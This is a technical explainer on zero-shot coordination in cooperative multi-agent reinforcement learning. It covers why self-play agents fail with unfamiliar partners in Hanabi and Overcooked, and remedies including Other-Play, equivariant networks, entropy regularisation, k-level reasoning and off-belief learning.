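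The researchers also worked out what some hints meant by counting how often each move followed another. After any colour hint from one ACHA agent, its partner discarded its fourth card about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent of turns overall. Another ACHA agent used different colours to tell its partner which card to play. Agents also disagreed about which card a rank hint referred to.

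The twelve agents all used the Simplified Action Decoder. They averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play. One bad agent can't explain the low score, because leaving out the worst of the twelve only raises it to 3.02.

Hu and colleagues decoded the hints of two of these agents, the one that did best with strangers and its worst partner. The first agent used a hint about one particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other read the same hint as "play your second card".

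Suppose the first agent wants its partner to discard a useless card and recover a hint token, but the partner plays a different card instead. Unless that card fits on a stack, the team loses a life and a card it may have needed, and doesn't get the token. Using the wrong code is therefore worse than having no code, just as Bob would have done better to decline than to guess.

### Four causes of failure

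The colour codes suggest that agents fail with strangers because separate training runs make opposite choices between options that are exactly alike. This explains many failures, but others have different causes and need different remedies.

**Broken symmetries.** In the Cat and Dog game, swapping "on" and "off" leaves the rules unchanged, so any code that uses the light works equally well with the two signals swapped. Hanabi's five colours can likewise be rearranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways without changing the rules. If each colour tells a player to play a different one of their five cards, the code has 120 equally good versions. Two training runs that each pick a version at random agree on one colour out of five on average, and on all five only once in 120 times.

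**A convention can be arbitrary without breaking any symmetry.** The ACHA agent that used any colour hint to mean "discard your fourth card" treated all the colours alike, so renaming them would not change its rule, but a stranger still has no reason to guess it. Hu and colleagues found a similar rule, "any colour means play your fifth card", in an agent whose training was designed to stop it from giving colours different meanings.

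Even sensible conventions can conflict in this way. Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and your partner has just drawn the red 3. You could point it out by saying "3" or "red". *Off-Belief Learning* describes agents that prefer to hint ranks and agents that prefer to hint colours, and the two kinds work poorly together. Ranks and colours play different roles, so swapping one for the other is not a symmetry of the game.

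Self-play agents can come to rely on long chains of inference because their training partner always follows them. A stranger may not, even if it shares most of their conventions. If it follows each step with probability 0.9, it gets through five steps in a row only $0.9^5 \approx 59$ per cent of the time. According to research that Hu and colleagues cite, people usually reason only a few steps deep about each other, and fewer when they expect the others to be inexperienced.

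SmartBot, the program with hand-written rules, works out what its cards must be from its partner's moves, assuming that the partner is also SmartBot. With any other partner, it can end up ruling out every possibility for a card it is holding. When Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA agents, it crashed because those agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams scored zero. Agents trained by self-play can also rely on the assumption that their partner plays as they do, even though nobody programmed it into them.

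**Unfamiliar states.** An agent may fail because its partner leads it into a state it never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice has to press one of several buttons. Whichever she presses, a numbered bulb lights up, and its number is odd for one pet and even for the other. Bob can always work out the answer from the bulb, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Agents from ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when matched with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had never learned how to respond to the other bulbs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

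Gessler and colleagues then measured how much this matters in the original Overcooked. They trained ten pairs of cooks by ordinary self-play and ten more the same way, except that they repeatedly had cooks from different pairs in the second group play together, saved every tenth state, and started practice games from those states. Each cook still learned only with its own partner, so the cooks could not develop conventions shared across pairs.

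| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: strangers | Extra states: own partner | Extra states: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap. In the other three, the extra states closed 40 per cent of the gap in Coordination Ring, 87 per cent in Forced Coordination and 58 per cent in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes mostly from unfamiliar states. That fits Forced Coordination well and Counter Circuit fairly well, but more than half of the gap in Coordination Ring remained. The test was also favourable to this explanation, because the extra states came from games among the same agents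 that later served as the strangers.

Human partners can create unfamiliar states that agent partners don't. Gessler and colleagues tried some earlier Overcooked agents, available online, in the Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, although every step of making the soup was still possible. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again.

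Starting from extra states helps much less when one player has to tell the other something. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, only one cook can see which recipe to make. Self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with strangers. Starting from extra states raised the score with strangers only to −17. The agents had developed private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Strangers who saw these signals often stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish.

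### How much the gap varies

The score of 2.52 comes from one program with one set of training choices. Rainbow also learns by self-play, but Bard and colleagues found that its separate runs learned nearly the same strategy, in which most hints give a rank and usually mean that the newest card is playable. They suggest this is partly because Rainbow has no memory beyond the last move, which rules out most complicated codes. They also suggest that because Rainbow loses nearly all its early games while trying random moves, every run may begin learning from much the same estimates.

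The version of the Simplified Action Decoder that Hu and colleagues later tested with people scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed. They had picked it for its good cross-play results, so its scores don't show how such agents typically perform. Adding the auxiliary task of predicting which cards are playable raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65 across the same twelve combinations of network and seed.

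A single training setting can matter as much. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained another standard self-play program for two-player Hanabi and changed only how strongly it rewarded agents for varying their moves. The cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45. The self-play scores were 24.51 and 24.48, so testing the agents only with their own partners would have shown almost no difference.

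## Can training remove conventions that depend on arbitrary labels?

Private colour codes seem the easiest of these failures to prevent. If two agents misunderstand each other only because "red" in one training run means what "yellow" means in another, a designer can try to change the training so that no colour can acquire a private meaning. Hu and colleagues did this with a method called Other-Play, which they introduced using the ten-lever example mentioned earlier.

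### The lever game

Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Without labels, players can't tell the nine apart, so a player who wants the full point has to pick one of them at random. Two players who do this match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9.

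Mixing the two plans doesn't help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability $r$ and otherwise picks at random among the nine, the average score is

$$0.9\,r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{9}.$$

The expected payoff starts at 0.11 when $r = 0$, dips just below 0.10, and then climbs to 0.9 when $r = 1$. Two strangers would still do best by choosing the odd lever if it paid only 0.2, because it is the only lever they can both identify.

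Self-play training never learns to choose the odd lever, since two agents that learn together can agree on one of the others and score 1. Hu and colleagues ran each method 30 times and found that self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs, while Other-Play agents scored 0.9 with both.

### How Other-Play works

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. A symmetry $\phi$ relabels the states, the actions and the observations, each one-to-one, without changing the rules. For all states $s$ and $s'$, actions $a$ and observations $o$,

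$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$
$$R(\phi(s), \phi(a), \phi(s')) = R(s, a, s'),$$
$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = O(o \mid s, a).$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of the next state, $R$ the reward and $O$ the probability of an observation. Hu and colleagues' example is a robot in a room with its goal at the centre. Mirroring the room from left to right is a symmetry if the commands "left" and "right" also swap. Swapping only the commands is not a symmetry, because the robot would then move the wrong way.

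A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ does in the relabelled situation what $\pi$ does in the original one:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

If $\pi$ uses a red hint to mean "discard your first card" and $\phi$ swaps red and blue, then $\phi(\pi)$ uses a blue hint to mean the same thing.

Where self-play maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, Other-Play relabels one of the two policies at random before they play. If $\Phi$ is the set of all the game's symmetries and each is equally likely, the objective is

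$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

In the lever game, a pair that always pulls the third lever scores 1 in self-play. Under this objective it averages 1/9, because the relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine levers worth 1. Relabelling never moves the lever worth 0.9, so a pair that pulls it still scores 0.9. In the Cat and Dog game, relabelling makes Bob misread the light half the time, so the average score for signalling falls from 10 to 0, while removing the wall still scores 5.

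When two strangers meet, both of them have made arbitrary choices, but the objective shuffles only one player. Hu and colleagues proved that this makes no difference. Their proof uses two facts:

- Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score, because they are playing the same game under other names.
- Combining every symmetry in $\Phi$ with one fixed symmetry gives the same set in a different order, just as shuffling an already shuffled pack leaves it equally random.

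Write $J_{OP}(\pi)$ for the Other-Play return. Then

$$\begin{aligned} J_{OP}(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi_2(\pi_2))\right] \\ &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi_2)))\right] \\ &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\right]. \end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from the first fact, and the third line follows from the second fact. The last expression is the average score of two players who each independently draw a relabelling and play according to it.

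Designers who share no labels can't steer training towards one version of a policy rather than a relabelled copy, so training is equally likely to produce any version. Other-Play picks the policy that scores best under those conditions. Hu and colleagues concluded that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different method, and that no other method they could agree on would score higher. The argument assumes that all the best policies are relabelled copies of one another, which isn't true of every game.

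### Recolouring Hanabi

The symmetries in Hanabi are the 120 ways of rearranging the colours. At the start of every practice game, each player gets its own random recolouring, which applies to the cards, stacks and hints. The training program translates each player's moves back into the real colours.

Suppose Alice sees red as blue and Bob sees it as white. When Alice points out a playable "blue" card in Bob's hand, Bob learns that the card is "white". He also sees the red stack as white, so he still knows where the card belongs. But Alice can't teach him that "blue" means "discard your first card", because he sees her "blue" as a different colour from game to game.

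Other-Play requires no other change to training, so a designer can add it to any self-play program. Hu and colleagues added it to the Simplified Action Decoder, with and without the auxiliary card-prediction task, using the same twelve combinations of network and seed as before.

| Training | Own partner | Strangers | Strangers, without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
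| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised the agents' average score with unfamiliar partners by almost 13 points and barely lowered their score with their own partners. Card prediction alone raised the score with unfamiliar partners by 15 points, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages all agents to rely on grounded information and on confident predictions about their cards. It is less general than Other-Play because someone who knew Hanabi had to decide what was worth predicting. Combining the two methods raised the score by another 4.4 points and made the agents more uniform. Leaving out the worst agent then raised the average by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.4 for card prediction alone. The best of these agents also did better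 with human partners than a self-play agent did.

The three Other-Play agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but agents with larger networks developed different strategies and scored lower, so recolouring had evidently left some arbitrary choices open.

One of them was the rule "any colour means play your fifth card", used by the best Other-Play agent's worst partner. The best agent mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what the card was before giving a rank hint. A partner that responds by playing its fifth card may well lose a life. The rule treats all colours alike, so it satisfies $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every recolouring $\phi$ and scores as well under the Other-Play objective as in self-play.

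### When there are several best answers

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the setting, with its randomly renumbered copies, as the label-free coordination game. The problem is to find the training method with the highest expected score when every designer uses it. They showed that Other-Play doesn't always solve this problem.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. They can only guess in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. Half the time they match by luck, and then they have something in common to build on. Both can repeat their lever, or both can switch to the other one. Either rule guarantees a point in the second round. If they didn't match, they guess again, so each rule is worth

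$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

After a mismatch, it would help if one player switched to the other's choice, but the players are interchangeable too. Treutlein and colleagues' version of Other-Play randomly swaps the players as well as the labels, so they can't agree in advance on which player should switch.

"Repeat" and "switch" are equally good, and Other-Play doesn't favour either. Renaming the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other, because the new names apply to both rounds. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always miss in the second round whenever they match in the first, and their average score is −1/2. If half of all training runs learn each rule, players from different runs average 0, the same as if they guessed in both rounds. In the experiments, the two rules did emerge about equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest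 that the gap of more than 8 points that Other-Play left in Hanabi may have the same cause, in which case better optimisation wouldn't close it.

They repaired the method by adding a tie-break:

1. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, up to 32 in the experiments.
2. A program rewrites the record of each game without labels, giving the number 0 to the first item that appears, 1 to the next new item, and so on. Pulling the same lever twice becomes "0, 0" whichever lever it was, and switching becomes "0, 1".
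3. A neural network with random but fixed settings, the same for all designers, turns each record into a number.
4. The designer keeps the policy with the highest average number.

With enough policies to choose from, this method raised scores with unseen partners to near the maximum. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an idealised version solves the label-free coordination problem, and that no designer can do better by switching to another method if the others use it.

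They took the proof as evidence against their own formalisation of the problem, because this tie-break is the kind of arbitrary agreement described earlier, which the ban on labels doesn't prevent. A natural preference for simple rules could justify "repeat", but some games have no natural tie-break.

In another example from Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an extra task in a third round. The task doesn't affect the first two rounds, but it makes the players distinguishable. Under the best Other-Play policies, one particular player must now give way after a mismatch, and the choice of player is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both players guess again, as strangers probably would. No optimal solution to the label-free problem allows this, because guessing again scores lower than a rule about who gives way. Both problems motivate their proposal that designers share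 only high-level ideas.

### Building the symmetries into the network

Other-Play trains an agent on relabelled games, but the agent may learn only imperfectly that they are equivalent. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built this equivalence into the network instead. If the colours are swapped in everything the agent has seen, an equivariant policy chooses the same move with its colours swapped in the same way. Such an agent can still give a red hint because a card is red, but it can't treat red hints as a different kind of signal from blue ones.

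Any network can be made equivariant by averaging. The program recolours the agent's history $\tau$ in several ways, runs the network $f$ on each version, translates the outputs back into the original colours and takes the mean:

$$S(f)(\tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\phi \in G} \phi^{-1}\big(f(\phi(\tau))\big).$$

The set of recolourings $G$ has to be closed, meaning that applying any two in a row gives another recolouring in the set. Averaging over all 120 would take too much computation, so Muglich and colleagues used smaller sets. One has the five rotations of a fixed order of colours, and the other adds five that also reverse the order. They trained agents on recolourings from one of these sets and averaged over the whole set when the agents played.

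| Training | Average with strangers | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play, 120 recolourings | 15.32 | 30.8% |
| Averaging over 5 recolourings | 15.45 | 24.3% |
| Averaging over 10 recolourings | 16.08 | 19.7% |

The improvement in the average score is about the size of its standard error, but the agents that used ten recolourings clearly lost all their lives less often than the Other-Play agents. Those lost games score zero, so the surviving games averaged about 20 points for the agents that used ten recolourings and 22 for the Other-Play agents.

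A designer can also average a finished agent's outputs without retraining it. With ten recolourings, this raised the score with strangers for every kind of agent that Muglich and colleagues tried:

| Agents | As trained | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning, a simpler self-play method | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
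| Off-Belief Learning, a method that controls how agents interpret moves | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Averaging leaves a fully equivariant network unchanged, so the improvement in the Other-Play agents shows that they hadn't completely learned the symmetries. The small gain for the Simplified Action Decoder shows the limits of the technique. If an agent has a strong colour code, averaging blends several contradictory codes, and the result can be close to random play, which is equivariant but useless to a partner.

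This approach still requires the designer to know some of the symmetries, but with ten of the 120 it matched or beat Other-Play using all 120.

### Learning which policies are interchangeable

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) widens the definition of a symmetry. An ordinary symmetry leaves every rule of the game unchanged, whereas an expected return symmetry only has to turn the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well. In one small game from the paper, two players score a point immediately if they both choose 0, and reach the same total by a different path if they both choose 1. Swapping 0 and 1 changes the rules, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry, but it turns one perfect team into another. Two training runs can disagree about such a choice just as they can about colours.

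To find these symmetries in Hanabi, each designer follows the same steps:

1. Train six agents by self-play and freeze them.
2. Choose two of the game's moves at random and swap them, so that an agent that tries to make one makes the other.
3. Train another network to alter what the frozen agents observe until they score well again despite the swap. A swap and an alteration that together preserve the score are approximately an expected return symmetry.
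4. Do this for 64 swaps and keep the 11 results that preserve the score best.
5. Train new agents with Other-Play, using these 11 transformations instead of the recolourings.

The frozen agents have to make some inferior moves during the search. Otherwise the network would learn nothing about situations that good players avoid, and the transformation could be arbitrary in those situations. The search also takes a lot of computation, because each of the 64 transformations requires more than two billion turns of play.

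| Training | Own partner | Average with strangers | Median with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play, 120 true symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

These agents use a different base program from Hu and colleagues' agents, so the 8.61 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15.32. In this experiment, 11 approximate symmetries that the agents found themselves worked far better than the complete list of real ones, probably because they change conventions that recolouring leaves intact. For example, swapping two cards in a player's hand could turn "any colour means play your fifth card" into "any colour means play your fourth". An agent that practises with partners who follow each version can't rely on either convention.

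The result in OvercookedV2 is much less convincing. The gap between the agents' scores with their own partners and with strangers almost closed because the agents became much worse at the game. Their average score with strangers rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but their score with their own partners fell from 162 to 28.

Muglich and colleagues also tested a two-round lever game with three identical levers. If the players match in the first round, both repeat their choice, since switching would leave two levers to choose between. If they don't match, both move to the lever neither has used. They score a point in the first round a third of the time and in the second round every time, for an average of 4/3. The method recovered all six ways of rearranging the levers without being told any of them. With only two levers, it fails for the same reason as Other-Play: no relabelling of actions and observations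 turns "repeat" into "switch". The method's success also depends heavily on which self-play policies the designer starts with.

### Rewarding varied moves

Forkel and colleagues needed neither known nor learned symmetries, only a larger bonus for varied moves. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the agent's choice,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau)\log \pi(a \mid \tau),$$

which is zero if the agent always makes the same move in a given situation and highest if all its moves are equally likely. A number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

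The button game shows why this works. If your partner presses A with probability $p$, pressing A is worth $p$ to you and pressing B is worth $1 - p$. An agent that weighs this difference against the bonus presses A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(2p-1)/\alpha})$. Two such agents stop changing when

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2p-1)/\alpha}}.$$

With a small bonus, $\alpha = 0.25$, there are solutions at about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The solution at 0.5 is unstable, so an accidental lean towards either button grows, and different runs end up on different buttons. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, the only solution is 0.5, and the bonus cancels any accidental lean before it can become a convention.

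Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold like this. Above it, training ends at the same joint policy wherever it starts. That policy must respect every symmetry of the game, because otherwise relabelling it would give a second end point. The proof covers idealised training that follows exact gradients and stores separate probabilities for every possible history. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to training with noisy estimates, but the researchers found a mistake and now present that part as a conjecture.

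The proof requires a bonus that depends only on how varied the current move is, which is how the standard program already calculates it. A bonus that also rewards agents for reaching situations where they will have many options later can encourage them to break a symmetry.

Agents trained with a large bonus play rather randomly, so after training each one switches to always making its most probable move. In Hanabi, this costs little with the agents' own partners and makes an enormous difference with strangers, especially in larger games:

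| Players | Low bonus: own partners | Low bonus: strangers | High bonus: own partners | High bonus: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low bonus is $\alpha = 0.01$, and the high bonus is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. Another network design raised the five-player score with strangers to 23.59. Each figure comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences are far larger than the variation between runs. The previous best two-player score with strangers was 24.30, from a refinement of Off-Belief Learning.

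Agents trained with different bonuses also cooperated well if both bonuses were high and similar. Agents that remembered only their latest observation needed a much larger bonus than agents with a longer memory. Forkel and colleagues argue that a player with no memory has to convey more with each signal, and so depends more on specialised conventions. This is in tension with the earlier suggestion that Rainbow's runs agreed with each other partly because a short memory rules out complicated codes.

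### Where a high bonus fails

Above the threshold, an agent comes to prefer the moves that work best with a partner who still plays partly at random. This favours true, useful hints over private codes, but it can also rule out good plans that need a reliable partner.

Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of Cat and Dog in which ending the game earns 1 point and removing the wall loses either 3 or 8. When removing the wall loses 3 points, it is still better than ending the game if Bob then names the pet correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. With a large enough bonus, every run learned to remove the wall and have Bob name the pet he saw. When removing the wall loses 8 points, Bob has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. A bonus large enough to prevent private codes makes him less accurate than this, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point, even though removing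 the wall would earn 2 points overall if Bob always named the pet he saw.

A high bonus also fails in the lever game. When both players are nearly random, the partner pulls any given lever about a tenth of the time. Each of the nine full-payoff levers is then worth about 0.10 and the odd one about 0.09, so each agent ranks the odd lever last. When the agents switch to their most probable move, they guess among the nine and score 0.11 on average with a stranger. Forkel and colleagues give a smaller example with two levers that pay 3 and one that pays 2. A high bonus leads to an average of 1.5, although the players could be sure of 2 by choosing the odd lever. The method with the best Hanabi score therefore fails to choose the odd lever, which is the solution Other-Play was designed to find.

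In some games, no option stands out once arbitrary labels are ignored. In the Card Alignment Game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two agents have to pick the same card out of five, and each sees the cards in its own random order and colours. Other-Play stops them from learning "always pick green" but gives them no other way to choose. The paper proposes letting each agent see which card its partner's network is attending to, over seven steps, before they make their final choices. This raised scores with unfamiliar partners in this game and two others. But it works only if the partner's attention is visible, which it may not be when the partner comes from another designer.

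### Is self-play itself at fault?

Forkel and colleagues trained their agents only through self-play, yet in two-player Hanabi these agents did better with unfamiliar partners than agents from any of the methods designed for that purpose. Self-play alone therefore does not explain the failures in Hanabi. Whether the agents could work with other partners depended on the bonus, which researchers usually tune only for self-play.

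The result also makes earlier comparisons harder to interpret. The self-play baselines in *Expected Return Symmetries* and in Forkel and colleagues' low-bonus test use the same basic algorithm, but one averaged 4.02 with strangers and the other 15.45. A special method that beats one of these baselines may be correcting poorly chosen settings as much as a flaw in self-play.

The self-play score is still the wrong thing to maximise. In Cat and Dog, the highest-scoring teams use a private code, and a large bonus helps by keeping agents from reaching that maximum. Giving up the code halves the score in that game. In Hanabi, the two-player agents with the high bonus scored only 0.03 points less with their own partners, so private codes can't have been worth much. Yokai is also a harder case than Hanabi. Wolski and colleagues found that raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 improved their Other-Play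 agents' performance in Yokai, but when Forkel and colleagues relied on the bonus alone, the gap between scores with partners and with strangers closed only once the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

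## Can agents agree on what a move means without agreeing in advance?

Other-Play makes agents treat all five colours alike, but it still allows a rule such as "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card". Another approach starts every designer with the same uninformed player and works out the meaning of each move from there. If every step has only one possible result, designers who work separately will reach the same meanings without having chosen any of them.

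### Reasoning in levels

Economists have for decades modeled how people play unfamiliar games as a chain of reasoning that starts from random play. In k-level reasoning, a level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the levels below. Random moves have no agreed meaning, so the chain doesn't start from a convention.

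The Cat and Dog game shows what can go wrong. Alice can signal with a light, remove the wall so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game. A level-1 Alice assumes that Bob will choose at random between saying "cat", saying "dog" and declining to guess, even when he can see the pet. The table compares this Bob with one who replies sensibly but infers nothing from the light.

| Alice's move | Average reward if Bob replies at random | Average reward if Bob replies sensibly |
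|---|---|---|
| Sets the light on or off | (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Removes the wall | 0.17 − 5 = −4.83 | 5 |
| Ends the game | 1 | 1 |

The level-1 Alice ends the game for 1 point and misses the safe solution, which is worth 5. Assuming that a partner moves at random is a cautious way to interpret the partner's past moves but a poor way to predict future ones.

An exact calculation would find the safe solution at level 2. A level-1 Bob who has practised with a random Alice should name the pet when he sees it and decline to guess when he sees only the light, so the level-2 Alice should remove the wall. But when Hu and colleagues trained a cognitive hierarchy on this game, the higher levels learned private light codes instead and scored +10 or −10 with partners from other runs. Noise in training is a likely reason. Declining earns Bob only 0.5 points more on average than guessing,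 and each guess wins or loses 10, so he can easily learn a habit such as saying "dog" when the light is on. The next Alice then earns 10 by using his habit.

The same assumption slows learning in longer games. Even when no information is hidden, a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves before it plays perfectly, because the lower levels choose moves as if later play will be bad.

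### From failure to success in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tried both methods in Hanabi while developing Other-Play. After five levels, their cognitive-hierarchy agents averaged 7.22 points with copies of themselves and 2.04 with agents from other runs. The k-level agents' scores with agents from other runs fluctuated between levels, from 6.87 at level 9 to 2.05 at level 10. Training five levels of the hierarchy took several days, while ordinary self-play reached 23 points in under 20 hours. They wrote that they should have expected the failure, since both methods also fail in the lever game. The odd lever is the worst choice with a partner who pulls levers at random, so no level learns to pick it.

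Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) got much better results in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by changing the training schedule. The usual schedule trains one level, freezes it and moves on to the next. They trained five levels at the same time, regularly updating each level's copy of the one below. Training all five took 24 hours, as long as a single level had taken before.

| Partner of a level-5 agent | One level at a time | All levels together |
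|---|---|---|
| The level-4 agent it trained with | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| Level-4 agents from other runs | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Level-5 agents from other runs | 17.17 | 22.14 |

When the levels were trained one at a time, each agent learned the quirks of one frozen partner. It lost all its lives in 0.4 per cent of games with that partner, but in about 20 per cent of games with level-4 agents from other runs. In more than 90 per cent of these losses, the agent had rated the fatal play as good and every safe alternative as bad, which suggests it was in situations it had never learned to judge.

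When all the levels train together, each agent's partner starts out nearly random and keeps changing, so the agent sees more kinds of situations. Because the partner's habits don't last, the agent can't read much into any particular move and has to rely more on grounded information. To check that changing habits make moves harder to interpret, Cui and colleagues trained a network to guess hidden cards from a level-1 agent's moves. Its guesses were worse when the games came from many stages of the agent's training than when they all came from the finished agent.

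Even when trained one level at a time, Cui and colleagues' agents scored 17.17 with strangers, compared with 2.05 in the first attempt, so the training program, rather than k-level reasoning itself, probably caused some of the early failure. Their best agent scored 23.29 with strangers. It was a best response to all five levels at once, with most of the weight on the top two.

### Interpreting the past and planning the future

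Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the random player for interpreting past moves and drops it for predicting future ones. It takes a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and produces a new policy $\pi_1$. An agent that plays $\pi_1$ chooses its move as follows:

1. It works out which hidden cards are likely, as if $\pi_0$ had made every move so far.
2. For each move it could make, it estimates the team's total reward if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from then on. The other players will interpret its move as if $\pi_0$ had made it, so the estimate allows for that too.
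3. It picks the move with the highest estimate.

Write $\tau^i$ for everything that player $i$ has seen and done, and $\tau$ for the full history of the game, including the cards that player $i$ can't see. Many full histories fit the same $\tau^i$. The player's belief gives each of them the probability $P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$ that it would have if all the players had followed $\pi_0$. The value of the player's position is then

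$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\,P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0),$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the reward the team can expect from $\tau$ onwards if everyone plays $\pi_1$. Hu and colleagues call this value counterfactual because the players haven't really been following $\pi_0$. If $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)$ is the corresponding value of making the move $a$ next, the new policy is

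$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}.$$

When $T$ is small, the agent almost always picks the best move. If two moves are equally good, it picks each equally often, so it never has to break a tie arbitrarily.

### Why every run should give the same policy

Hu and colleagues proved that for any $\pi_0$ and any $T$ above zero, there is exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. In Cat and Dog, Bob moves last. If he sees only the light, he assumes that a random Alice set it, so a cat and a dog are equally likely. Guessing is worth 0 on average and declining is worth 0.5, so he declines. If he sees the pet, he names it. Alice knows how he will reply to each of her moves, and the right-hand column of the table above gives their values. She removes the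 wall. All ten of Hu and colleagues' training runs found this solution, and every Alice scored 5 when paired with every Bob.

In self-play, Bob's best reply to the light depends on how Alice uses it, and her best use of it depends on how Bob replies. Off-belief learning removes this circularity because Bob's interpretation depends only on $\pi_0$.

Two designers who agree on $\pi_0$ and $T$ should therefore end up with the same policy, and their agents should play as well with each other as with copies of themselves. "Assume that past moves were random" is also the kind of high-level idea that Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share.

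A second theorem limits how much worse the new policy can be than the old one:

$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max} T}{e},$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the greatest possible number of moves in the game and $e \approx 2.718$. The loss disappears as $T$ approaches zero. A designer can therefore use $\pi_1$ as the starting policy for a second round, which gives level 2, then use level 2 to make level 3, and expect the score to rise or stay the same.

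Another theorem describes what happens when $\pi_0$ ignores private information, as a random player does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a full history is

$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)\,\pi_0(a_t)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau')\,\pi_0(a_t)}.$$

The factor $\pi_0(a_t)$ is the same in every term, so it cancels, leaving only the information the rules reveal. As $T$ approaches zero, $\pi_1$ becomes an optimal grounded policy, the best way to play if nobody infers anything from anyone's choices. Agents that play it still give hints because they expect their partners to act on the facts those hints reveal.

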